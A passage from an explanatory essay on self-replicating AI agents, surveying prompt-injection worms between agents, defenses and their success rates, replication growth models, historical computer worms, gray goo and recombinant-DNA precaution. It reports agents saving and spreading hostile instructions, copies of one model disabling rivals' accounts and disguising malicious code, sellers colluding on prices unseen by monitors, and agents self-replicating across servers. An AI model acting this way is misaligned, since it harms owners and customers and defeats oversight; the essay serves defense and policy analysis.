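Later studies measured what the agents did on the site. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10 percent of posts received almost 97 percent of the upvotes, a more unequal division than in human social systems. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities. So the agents influenced one another, at least in how they posted. Papadopoulos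 and colleagues looked for ideas that spread by leading each agent to pass them on. They found several attempts to spread such ideas, but no evidence that any had been very successful.

The talk of liftoff has held up badly. Meta's purchase of the site in March 2026 shows that the company saw value in it, but not that the site's agents had become independent. The security worries have held up much better, because many of the agents also worked as personal assistants or programmers, so a stranger's post could reach a machine with access to its owner's files and accounts.

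### How a message becomes a replicator

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the contents of an email as parts of the same text, and it can mistake one for the other. A message can therefore copy itself if it leads an agent to save it and send it on.

A message that agents pass to one another keeps spreading only if each affected agent passes it to more than one new agent on average. If one contact in five succeeds, each affected agent must contact more than five others on average.

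Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, demonstrated a worm that spread between email assistants. They called it Morris II, after an internet worm of 1988. They built assistants that stored incoming mail and consulted it when drafting new messages, and tested them on real emails from the energy company Enron. A hostile message stored by one assistant could reappear in a later draft and reach the next assistant, along with private information from other emails. About one in every five emails the assistants generated compromised a new assistant. The researchers tested the worm in a laboratory on software they had written, not on commercial products.

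The researchers also built a filter that looked for suspicious similarities between what a model read and what it wrote. It caught every worm in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of legitimate messages. At that rate, if one message in 10,000 carried a worm, the filter would raise about 150 false alarms for every worm it caught.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw agents, which people were already using, instead of purpose-built assistants. These agents keep files of standing instructions and reread them at the start of every session. On an isolated network, the researchers ran 2,250 trials with five models, three routes of infection and three kinds of harmful instruction. The researchers counted a trial as successful only if an agent saved the hostile text in its standing instructions, acted on it after a restart and passed it on.

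Overall, 63 percent of trials succeeded. The success rate ranged from 40 percent with the most resistant model, Kimi K2.5, to 84 percent with the least resistant, MiniMax M2.5. Add-ons from a public marketplace succeeded most often, at 82 percent, compared with 55 percent for direct messages. Repeated attempts raised the success rate with DeepSeek V3.2 from 54 percent on the first attempt to 78 percent after up to three.

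Direct messages became less effective as agents reworded them. In chains limited to five hops between agents, these messages traveled an average of 3.0 hops, while add-ons, which agents passed along as unchanged files, averaged 4.8. Von Neumann's machine avoided similar changes by copying its description without interpreting it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues saw the same drift in chains of up to ten hops. A message promoting American dominance turned into a remark about the agents' dependence on a common type of computer system. Messages that changed this way often spread as well as before, so a message can keep replicating after it has stopped serving its writer's purpose.

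### Which defenses worked

Zhang and colleagues tested warnings that OpenClaw users had written for their own agents. With four of the models, attacks succeeded in 65 percent of trials without a warning. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55 percent, and the most specific warning, which told agents not to change their own instructions at a stranger's request, reduced it to 37 percent.

The researchers also tested two controls that don't depend on the model's judgment. One limits the commands an agent can run. The other is a sandbox, a sealed workspace that discards any changes when the session ends.

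| | Agent saved the message | Agent acted on it | Agent passed it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No added defense** | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| **Limits on commands** | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| **Sandbox** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Limits on commands prevented the immediate harm, but the agents still passed the message on. An owner who checked only for damage would conclude that the defense had worked. The sandbox stopped the spread by keeping the hostile text out of the files that the agent would reread, but it also prevents the agent from making useful permanent changes to its instructions.

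Hardly anyone seems to turn on OpenClaw's sandbox. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files that people had published online, and none had the sandbox switched on. Owners who publish their settings may be less careful than others, but OpenClaw left the sandbox off by default.

Papadopoulos and colleagues had much better results with warnings. A short paragraph about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, even against messages refined to overcome the warning. Some warned agents also persuaded infected ones to remove the hostile text. The two studies used mostly different models and different kinds of message, which may explain the difference. In the AgentWorm trials, the hostile text often ended up in the same file as the warning, and the model treated both as equally authoritative. A warning takes almost no effort and is worth adding, but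 an owner whose agent has access to anything valuable should not rely on it alone.

Messages that infect one agent can also spread to agents built on different frameworks. Zha and Wang (2026) demonstrated this across three hops in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*. They also developed a defense that controls what an agent can save and reread, and restricts its riskier actions after it has read untrusted text. It blocked every chain of infection they had demonstrated.

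None of these experiments shows how far a message would travel in public. Zhang and colleagues projected that about 95 percent of 40,000 OpenClaw agents could become infected, even if all of them used the most resistant model. But they assumed each infected agent would reach five others in every round of contact, and owners would clean up only 5 percent of infections per round. If owners cleaned up half, the projections fell to between 37 and 58 percent, depending on the model. The researchers accept that busy channels and watchful people would slow the spread further. When Papadopoulos and colleagues built a small replica of Moltbook, their method failed to produce a message that spread through posts alone. Agents were more suspicious of social media posts, and unrelated posts diluted the hostile one.

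### Agents with conflicting orders

Agents can also harm one another without any hostile message from outside. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* described an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite one program. Each had orders to use a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran the four-hour experiment 120 times with each model they tested.

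Agents running on every model soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Some of the malware copied itself, though the models did not. The agents really were undoing one another's work, although a TechRadar headline called them "paranoid". They mistook conflicting orders for hostility.

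The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, although in some one agent had first locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Communication made the machines safer in these runs. In many of the successful ones, the agents left notes explaining their orders, removed their malicious code and asked a person to step in.

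The experiment was built to produce a conflict, so it can't show how often one would arise in ordinary work. Anthropic says behavior it saw in real use inspired the test. Companies may well give agents incompatible orders by accident, and the simplest precaution is to prevent agents from disabling one another.

### Telling alarming talk from dangerous communication

In one experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues put six agents on a shared programming project and instructed one of them to spread a belief in AI supremacy. When the agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, others adopted the belief, declared that liberation was inevitable and discussed "purging" those that had not joined. They probed the cloud system they were running on in only one of 20 trials. Much more often, they wrote files that would preserve the message or help it spread. Those files deserve more attention than the slogans because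 they could influence an agent after the conversation had ended. Agents running on three other models, including GPT-5.4, did not adopt the belief.

Dangerous communication can also sound reasonable. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete to sell goods that cost each of them the same amount, and told each to maximize its own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One politely pointed out that a price war would hurt everyone's margins. A monitor that searched for threats or secret codes would have missed this agreement, which would have made customers pay more.

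A better test of whether a conversation matters is to remove it and see whether the agents' actions change. The sellers' private messages were good evidence of collusion, but blocking them did not stop it. When Anthropic closed every direct channel between the sellers, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws, which a self-copying program could use to break into computers. They found 266, while agents working separately found 21. But the agents with the forum processed about four times as much text and could search more widely. In the areas both groups searched, they found a similar number of flaws per unit of text processed. The forum let agents specialize and share tools, but most of the difference in total flaws came from longer and wider searching.

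## Whether a spreading replicator could be stopped

Waiting for evidence is much safer if people can still stop a replicator after it starts to spread. In that case, a government that waited too long would face an expensive cleanup, as many have after ordinary worms. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to release a model, being able to recall the model was enough to make immediate release the better choice. Defenders can stop a replicator only by removing copies faster than the remaining ones make more.

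### Growth and removal

Suppose each copy makes new copies at an average rate of *b* per day, and defenders remove copies at a rate of *d* per day, so that a copy lasts 1/*d* days on average. Starting from *N*₀ copies, the expected number after *t* days is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × exp[(*b* − *d*) × *t*]

The number grows if *b* is larger than *d*, and the replicator dies out if *d* is larger than *b*. A growing population doubles every 0.69/(*b* − *d*) days. If a copy needs three days on average to make another, *b* is 1/3, and the outcome depends on how long copies last:

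| Average life of a copy | What happens to the numbers | 100 copies become, after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| **No removal** | Double every 2.1 days | 2.2 million |
| **Six days** | Double every 4.2 days | About 15,000 |
| **Three days** | Stay level | 100 |
| **Two days** | Halve every 4.2 days | Fewer than one |

Even when defenders remove copies faster than new ones appear, eliminating them takes time. If copies last two days, 1,000 of them would still take about six weeks to fall to one.

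A small outbreak may also die out by luck. In this model, the chance that a single copy's line eventually dies out is *d*/*b*, which is 50 percent if copies last six days. With ten copies, the chance that every line dies out is about one in a thousand. Defenders therefore have by far their best chance at the beginning, and some escapes could end before anyone notices them.

The formula assumes that copies never run out of computers to infect. But if half of the machines that a copy tries are secure, *b* falls by half. When copies last six days, that is enough to stop the growth, so owners can stop a replicator without securing every machine. They do have to repair the weakness when they clean a machine. If they only delete the copy, the replicator can return, and in this example about half of the vulnerable machines would stay infected.

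### How fast an AI replicator might spread

Zhou and Freeman estimate that a replicator on household devices might have a "doubling time of days". That fits the example above, since their linked TV boxes would take about three days to finish a 100,000-token job. Each working copy would occupy 15 boxes, so 1,000 copies would need about 15,000. If half the copying attempts failed, *b* would halve again.

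Palisade's public simulator gives a far more alarming result. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that it projected 13,000 replicas of an agent in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. The simulator uses the copying times and success rates from the laboratory and gives the agents unlimited targets. After another 12 hours at that rate, there would be 169 million replicas, almost certainly more than the number of servers that could run them. Palisade presents the projection as an upper limit because the test computers had weak defenses and the researchers told the agents which machines to attack.

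The two estimates are so far apart mainly because they concern different hardware. Air and colleagues found that copying took 30 to 60 minutes on the powerful servers Palisade's agents used. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding such servers that are both reachable and poorly defended. Household devices are much more plentiful but much slower. At three days per doubling, one copy would take about six weeks to become 13,000.

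Speed matters because defenders take time to notice an intrusion. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies. In that time, a replicator that doubled every three days would grow from one copy to about ten. A replicator as fast as the simulated one would run out of suitable machines within about a day.

A replicator that copies its own weights to each new machine is easy to notice in most settings. The larger of Palisade's open-weight models takes up about 119 gigabytes, which would take 13 hours to send over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second. Scanning for targets and running a model also leave traces. The transfers would be harder to notice at companies that work with AI, where large transfers are routine, and Palisade's agents used several methods to make them. Downloading the weights from a public library would avoid the upload, although the replicator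 would then depend on a website that could block it.

Palisade also ran a chain of copies across four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. Crossing a border was no harder for the agent than moving within a country, but police and regulators would have needed four governments to cooperate.

### Lessons from earlier worms

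In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm to measure the size of the internet. According to *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next big security threat*, it reached roughly 10 percent of all connected computers within 24 hours and crashed systems at Harvard, Stanford and NASA. The percentage was a guess, since nobody had an exact count. A coding error made the worm copy itself much faster than Morris intended. He tried to send out instructions for removing it, but the network was too clogged to deliver them.

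Programmers at several universities analyzed the 1988 worm and circulated repairs within a couple of days. Some sites had disconnected themselves for protection, which also kept them from receiving the repairs. Within weeks, the Defense Department's research agency founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate future responses. The internet was small then, and many of its administrators knew one another, so the quick recovery is weak evidence of how fast people could clean up millions of household devices.

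Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped the WannaCry worm largely by luck after it disrupted British hospitals in May 2017. He noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web address and registered the address for about $10, not knowing that the worm was designed to shut down if the address answered. Halstead and Righetti call this an accidental kill switch in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) and say that it halted the attack after seven hours.

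Stopping the spread did not restore the files that WannaCry had locked, so a replicator can do irreversible harm even if defenders stop it the same day. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at about $1 billion. They think that, in the worst case, WannaCry or NotPetya, a worm released the following month, could have caused around $100 billion in damage with modest changes to the code. WannaCry also survived in altered versions that lacked the kill switch. In August 2018, more than a year after Hutchins registered the address, one of them halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

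The Conficker worm shows how long an infection can last even when the defenders are well organized. It appeared in November 2008, exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed the month before, and infected millions of computers. Every day it generated a list of 250 web addresses where its creators could leave new instructions. Security companies, researchers and the organizations that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group and registered or blocked the addresses in advance. The creators then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, but the group still largely kept them from controlling the infected machines.

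The group was much less successful at getting owners to clean their computers. In 2015 Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders had taken over the addresses, and that national cleanup programs had made no visible difference. If Conficker peaked at 10 million machines, a figure within the range of published estimates, the number of infected machines halved only about every 22 months.

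Cleanup was so slow that Conficker would have kept growing if it had still been infecting new computers at even a modest rate. It shrank because owners gradually repaired or replaced the vulnerable computers. In the growth model, *b* fell below *d*, even though *d* stayed very low.

### What an adaptive worm changes

An AI worm could keep *b* high even after owners repair a flaw. Guan and colleagues note that repairing a fixed set of flaws has so far been enough to interrupt a worm's spread, but their worm searched each machine for whatever weakness it had.

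Suppose every machine starts with three weaknesses, and owners repair each one with a probability of 80 percent, independently of the others. A fixed worm that needs one particular weakness can enter 20 percent of the machines. An adaptive worm that can use any of the three can enter 49 percent. If *b* was 1/3 before the repairs, defenders could stop the fixed worm by removing copies within 15 days on average, but they would have to remove copies of the adaptive one within about six days, and Conficker's victims often took years to remove that worm.

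Page (2026) reported in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that experts disagreed about how alarming this was. The title is right about repairing a single flaw, but goes too far if it means that repairs are useless. If owners in the example repaired 95 percent of the weaknesses instead of 80 percent, the adaptive worm could enter only 14 percent of the machines. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker arrives, though its owners would have to control it very tightly.

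The adaptive worm is also unlikely to have a simple off switch. WannaCry had one by accident, and a worm author who has read about it can avoid the same mistake. If the worm uses an open-weight model on hijacked machines, no company can end the outbreak by closing an account.

Some old defenses work against any worm, however cleverly it chooses its attacks. A worm can't reach a machine that has no connection to the machines it controls, so a company can divide its network to leave no route from a hijacked printer to the payroll server. The company can also check who is making every request, even inside the network, an approach called zero trust. Replacing passwords matters just as much, because a worm that has stolen one can use it to get back into a machine that its owner has just cleaned.

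An infection can also return through the backups. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns that if an infected agent can alter the backups, it may destroy them, or the owner may restore the infection along with the data. Replacing the model doesn't remove a hostile instruction stored in a saved memory or an add-on, so defenders have to check every place where one could persist.

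Matsuoka also shows why defenders should consider different kinds of machines together. The ratio *b*/*d* is the average number of new copies that a copy makes before defenders remove it. Suppose a copy on a laptop infects an average of 0.6 other laptops and 0.5 servers, and a copy on a server infects 0.6 other servers and 0.5 laptops. The replicator would die out among laptops alone or servers alone, but if it can move between them, each copy makes an average of 1.1 new ones, so it spreads.

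In Matsuoka's own example, which also uses invented numbers, the combined figure is 1.092, so new infections grow about 2.4-fold in ten generations. Isolating the agents and controlling what they can save reduces the figure to 0.381. After seven generations at that rate, 1,000 infections shrink to about one.

AI worms have weaknesses that defenders could exploit. Most copies of Guan and colleagues' worm relied on a model running on another machine. If defenders found and disconnected the few machines with powerful processors, many of the other copies would have no model to direct them until they reached another model. Defenders could also set up decoy machines full of misleading text. A model that wasted three days on a decoy would make no copies in that time, and a slow replicator could make very few such mistakes and still spread.

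### Agents that pay for their own computers

A replicator with enough money could rent computers instead of breaking into them. In 2024 METR described what it called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such agents would need an income, a way to turn it into computing power, and a way to resist people who tried to stop them.

Air and colleagues put the cost of renting a processor that can run their smaller models at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. An agent that earned $100 a day, honestly or by fraud, could pay for itself and one more copy. Because it rented its processors, it would not have to find vulnerable servers, a search that Air and colleagues consider the main obstacle for a replicator that spreads by hacking.

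However, agents that are paying customers depend on the companies that serve them. A cloud provider that recognized the agents could close all their accounts on the same day, and a payment company could cut off their income. Both could raise *d* far faster than millions of separate owners could. An agent could respond by using stolen identities and many small providers, so the result would depend on how well these companies check their customers and whether they warn one another.

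METR has since studied a related risk that arises earlier. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of the risk of rogue deployments of AI agents inside the companies that develop them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. An agent that misbehaves on its developer's servers is easier to stop than one that has left them, because a single company controls the machines and can shut them down if it notices in time.

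### Options on a global scale

Governments might consider far more drastic measures if ordinary cleanup failed. In November 2025 Vermeer, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, did a preliminary study of three ways to counter a rogue AI that had spread around the world: setting off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to create electromagnetic pulses, shutting down the global internet, and using specialized AI tools to fight the rogue system. Vermeer considered only options that the United States could in theory carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide reach.

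The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion would damage electronics over a wide area, including those that hospitals, water systems and power grids need. One explosion could not cover the planet, and copies on shielded or disconnected equipment might survive even if many were used. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the launches for an attack. Using a pulse would be hard to justify unless the replicator already threatened a catastrophe on the same scale.

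Shutting down the internet would do less permanent damage, but it would be extremely hard because the internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks and has no central switch. A shutdown would hold *b* close to zero while it lasted but would not change *d*, because the copies would remain on their machines and start spreading again when the connection returned. It would also stop defenders from sending out repairs, as happened at some sites that disconnected in 1988. A brief, local disconnection makes more sense, provided people use the time to clean the machines.

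Of the three, only specialized AI tools would directly raise *d*. A similar approach caused trouble in 2003, when somebody released Welchia, a worm that entered computers infected with the Blaster worm, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself. An AI tool that could enter any infected machine would need nearly the same abilities as the replicator and could become a second problem. A tool that owners installed voluntarily would be much safer, but it would miss the neglected machines where infections last longest.

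Governments would also have to work out who or what was behind the attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the source of the attack emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. The owner of an infected computer can disconnect it without knowing who released the worm, but a government asking another country to take machines offline would want to know whether that country was a fellow victim or the attacker.

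### Eradication and low numbers

Eradicating a replicator means removing every copy, including any on a computer that has been switched off for a year. To keep numbers low, defenders only need to remove copies at least as fast as new ones appear. Experience with earlier worms suggests that defenders can do this but very rarely eradicate a worm. Health authorities eradicated smallpox from nature by 1980, though two laboratories still keep samples. Unlike smallpox, a replicator can be downloaded, and anyone who saved its files could release it again.

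It would also be hard to confirm that a replicator was gone. Researchers could count the machines infected with Conficker because those machines kept contacting addresses that defenders controlled. A replicator that contacted only its next target would leave no such record. Defenders might not know how many copies existed, or even whether the number was rising.

Whether precaution requires eliminating every copy or only keeping the number low depends on how much harm a few copies can do. If the harm is mostly stolen electricity and computing time, people can live with a small surviving population, much as they live with spam. But they would have to pay for defenses indefinitely, and the surviving copies would tend to be the hardest to find.

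Keeping a replicator's numbers low may still leave a large risk if a single copy could cause a catastrophe. Suppose defenders hold it at 1,000 copies, and each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 1 percent a year, or 63 percent over a century. If the chance per copy were one in a billion, the total risk would be about one in a million a year, and few people would think eradication worth a large sacrifice.

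If a replicator can do little harm, precaution therefore requires defenders to prepare before an outbreak. Owners need clean backups and the ability to disconnect and clean their machines quickly, and companies need to know whom to call. Nobody has tested whether these preparations would raise *d* enough against an adaptive worm on real networks. If a single copy could cause a catastrophe, cleanup comes too late even if it eventually succeeds, so the precautions have to come before anyone releases the model or gives an agent the means to escape.

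## How past alarms turned out

Taking precautions before an outbreak makes sense only if people can tell serious warnings from false ones reasonably well. The closest precedents for AI replicators are the warnings about runaway nanomachines, genetically engineered bacteria and mirror bacteria, because each concerned something that could copy itself. But a few famous cases can't show how often warnings prove false, because alarms that caused an uproar are much easier to find in the records than ones a regulator dealt with quickly.

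Knowing the outcome also makes past decisions hard to judge. A reasonable precaution can look foolish afterward if the danger never came. So can a successful one, because a prevented disaster leaves no more evidence than one that was never going to happen. The panic over Facebook's chatbots was easy to dismiss because the researchers could explain what their programs had done, but nobody can check whether scientists prevented an epidemic by not doing an experiment.

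### Gray goo

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler described assemblers, molecular machines that would build products, including more assemblers, atom by atom. He warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could spread on the wind and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the gray goo problem. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler explained that he had feared the public would be so taken with the technology's benefits that it would ignore the risks.

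Joy's essay made the warning famous in April 2000. That same month Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, made a first attempt to calculate how fast such machines could consume living matter. If their total mass grows by a factor of about 2.7 every *τ* seconds, the time it takes to grow from *M*₀ to *M* is

*t* = *τ* × ln(*M* / *M*₀)

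The smallest machine Freitas thought plausible had about 70 million atoms and a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. All living things together contain enough carbon to make about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of these machines. With *τ* at 100 seconds, the machines would use up that carbon in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

Travel time and heat would both slow machines that copied themselves by consuming living matter. Machines drifting on the wind from a single release would need about a month to spread around the world, although someone who released them at a million sites could cut that to 40 minutes. Heat sets a stricter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machines would give off about 100 million joules, so converting all 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter would give off 5 × 10²³ joules. An Earth 4°C warmer would radiate roughly 10¹⁶ watts more into space. At that rate,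 the heat would take roughly 20 months (5 × 10⁷ seconds) to escape. Faster machines would heat the planet more, so people would notice them sooner. Freitas concluded that defenders who kept watch would have time to respond.

That conclusion depends on how much heat the machines produce. If they gave off only a thousandth as much, the final doubling could take as little as 17 minutes without boiling the water in their food, though Freitas knew of no design that efficient. He also considered airborne machines living on sunlight and carbon dioxide. These could go from blocking 1 percent of the sunlight to nearly all of it in about three and a half hours, so defenders would have to detect them much earlier, for example with sensitive dust monitors.

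Readers on technical mailing lists raised objections within weeks. McCluskey (2000) disputed the assumption that the heat the machines produced would limit them. Yudkowsky (2000) endorsed another reader's complaint that Freitas had pitted extremely advanced defenders against crude attackers. Gray goo could destroy the planet before anyone was able to build machines to inspect every cell on it. The second objection is more serious, because 20 months' warning is of little use if a defense takes decades to develop.

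Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on physical replicators that could forage for themselves. He exempted software simulations, which he considered essential preparation. He also wanted satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots and a long-term research program on defenses. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book, Freitas and Ralph Merkle argued that trying to block all molecular nanotechnology would make the world more dangerous, because the attempt would fail and mainly slow the responsible groups working on defenses. The two positions are compatible, because a moratorium on foraging machines would allow nearly all of the research to continue.

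The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, published voluntary guidelines for developers in 2000. It recommended that artificial replicators be unable to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could ensure this by making a replicator depend on a fuel or component that does not occur in nature. The institute also recommended encrypting the replicator's description so that any copying error would make the whole description useless. Von Neumann had wanted replicators that could evolve, and the guidelines were meant to prevent that. Nobody had a replicator to apply them to, so following them took almost no effort, and nobody knows how well they would have worked.

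### A factory on a desk

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented it as a scientific answer to an "overactive fear". Phoenix and Drexler argued that useful molecular manufacturing does not need machines that live and copy themselves in the open. A factory the size of a desktop printer, with tiny parts fixed in place, would be simpler and more efficient. It could make the parts for another factory, but only if someone supplied power, purified chemicals and instructions. Manufacturers would therefore have no reason to do the difficult engineering that a free-living replicator requires.

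A desktop factory cannot forage for materials, so it is much less likely to become a runaway replicator by accident. This is less reassuring about people who would build a replicator deliberately because it spreads. Drexler acknowledged that no physical law forbids runaway replication, and he considered deliberate uses of powerful technology the chief danger. The argument also applies poorly to AI agents. A useful agent may already be able to log in to other computers, install software and solve unexpected problems, so turning it into a replicator takes much less extra work.

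British newspapers reported in 2003 that Prince Charles feared gray goo. He later wrote that he had never used the expression and did not believe in the scenario. Also in 2003, the government asked the country's leading scientific and engineering academies to study nanotechnology. According to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), many participants at a workshop for the study thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. Some were more concerned that nanotubes and other tiny particles might harm people's health.

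The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) took much the same view. The academies found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future. They focused instead on manufactured nanoparticles, which already existed, and recommended that laboratories and factories treat them as hazardous and that people avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known.

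Drexler thought the scare had done damage. He wrote that researchers in other fields called nanotechnology wanted to distance themselves from gray goo, so they falsely denied that his original ideas could work, and that the resulting polarization "hindered research and discussion". His account has some support. In a published debate in 2003, the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley told Drexler that he and those around him had "scared our children". Smalley also argued that assemblers could not work, because chemistry does not allow a machine to pick up and place atoms one at a time.

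Drexler has a stake in the matter, however, and US government spending on nanotechnology rose while the scare was at its height, from $464 million in 2001 to about $1.2 billion in 2005. Little of that went to Drexler's kind of molecular manufacturing. But if most chemists agreed with Smalley, that work would have received little money even if nobody had heard of gray goo. The scare probably made discussion more bitter, but the evidence that it held back research is weak.

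### Recombinant DNA

Biologists faced a similar question about organisms they could actually make. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread the virus's genes among people, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

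About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed to end the pause for most experiments and to match containment to the estimated risk. Experiments that seemed nearly harmless needed only ordinary good practice. Riskier ones needed sealed cabinets and laboratories kept at low pressure, so that air would leak in rather than out. The participants still ruled out a few experiments, including some with highly dangerous microbes.

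They also wanted scientists to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Such bacteria were harder to develop than some had expected, but by 1976 the microbiologist Roy Curtiss had bred a strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients it was unlikely to find outside a lab. That June, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American research, issued binding rules for its grant holders.

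The NIH loosened its rules as evidence came in. Researchers found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very hard to turn into a dangerous one. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH led a direct test of the original fear. They exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumor virus and found that the DNA was far less infectious in that form than the virus itself. The agency relaxed the rules in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. In 2008 Berg wrote that researchers had since done countless experiments without a reported incident.

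The alarm was therefore false for most of the work it covered, but that alone doesn't make the response an overreaction. The pause did little harm, since it lasted about seven months and applied to a narrow set of experiments. The rules that followed were more burdensome. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took a team to a British military laboratory because the NIH required the highest level of containment for cloning the human insulin gene. The team came home with the rat gene instead, because it had contaminated their samples. Rivals working with the company Genentech built the human gene from chemicals, which the rules did not cover, and in September they announced that their bacteria had made human insulin. The rules caused Gilbert a great deal of trouble but probably delayed insulin for patients very little. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter.

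Other critics thought the scientists had asked too few questions. The organizers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory accidents, their area of expertise. Leaving out weapons looks especially bad in hindsight, because the Soviet Union was then setting up a secret program to make them with the same techniques. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard, gave outsiders more say. In 1976 it halted the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents, who heard months of testimony and then allowed the work under slightly stricter rules than the NIH's.

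Developers of AI could make the same mistake by testing whether a model will escape on its own and neglecting what a criminal might tell it to do. They would also find the Asilomar arrangement hard to copy. It worked partly because few laboratories had the necessary skills and most of them depended on public grants. Anyone can download an open-weight model, including hobbyists who have no grant to lose.

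### A review of 88 alleged false alarms

A few cases can illustrate both errors, but only a larger collection could show how common each one is. Hansen and Tickner tried to assemble such a collection for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases in which somebody claimed that regulators had acted against a danger that was not real. Most of the 88 cases they found came from a few critics of regulation, including Wildavsky.

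They then compared each claim with reviews by international scientific bodies or, if there were none, with national reviews and journal articles. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had imposed a measure to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence had established with "high confidence", which they defined as 67 percent or more, that the risk was absent. Only four cases met both conditions.

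| Verdict | Number of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Still undecided** | 32 | Cell phones and brain tumors |
| **Real risk** | 28 | Acid rain |
| **Alarm without regulation** | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| **Critics considered only part of the risk** | 7 | Nuclear power |
| **Trade-off between two risks** | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| **False alarm** | 4 | Saccharin |

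The other three false alarms were a 1976 campaign to vaccinate Americans against swine flu, the long American reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a plant disease returned. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced and is no reason to avoid warranted precautions.

The number of false alarms depends heavily on the definition. If all 32 undecided cases proved to be false alarms, the total would rise from four to 36. Adding the 11 alarms that led to no regulation would bring it to 47, just over half of all cases. Neither assumption is realistic, but some of the undecided cases already look more like false alarms. For example, a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between cell phones and brain cancer.

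Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that an earlier version of the study had labeled many uncertain risks as real. In some cases, he wrote, the researchers had treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements, or a statistical association as proof of causation. Such criteria could make even a nonexistent risk look real, which would explain why the study found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they stand by their main finding.

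The Scientific Alliance, a British group skeptical of much environmental regulation, complained on the Cambridge Network website that an alarm did not count unless a regulator had acted on it. The group wrongly reported the verdict on the MMR vaccine as undecided, but the vaccine illustrates its point well. No authority restricted MMR, but frightened parents refused it. When measles broke out around Swansea in 2012 and 2013, with more than 1,000 reported cases, many of those who fell ill were children and teenagers who had missed the vaccine. The alarm over gray goo would not count either, even if Drexler were right that it harmed research.

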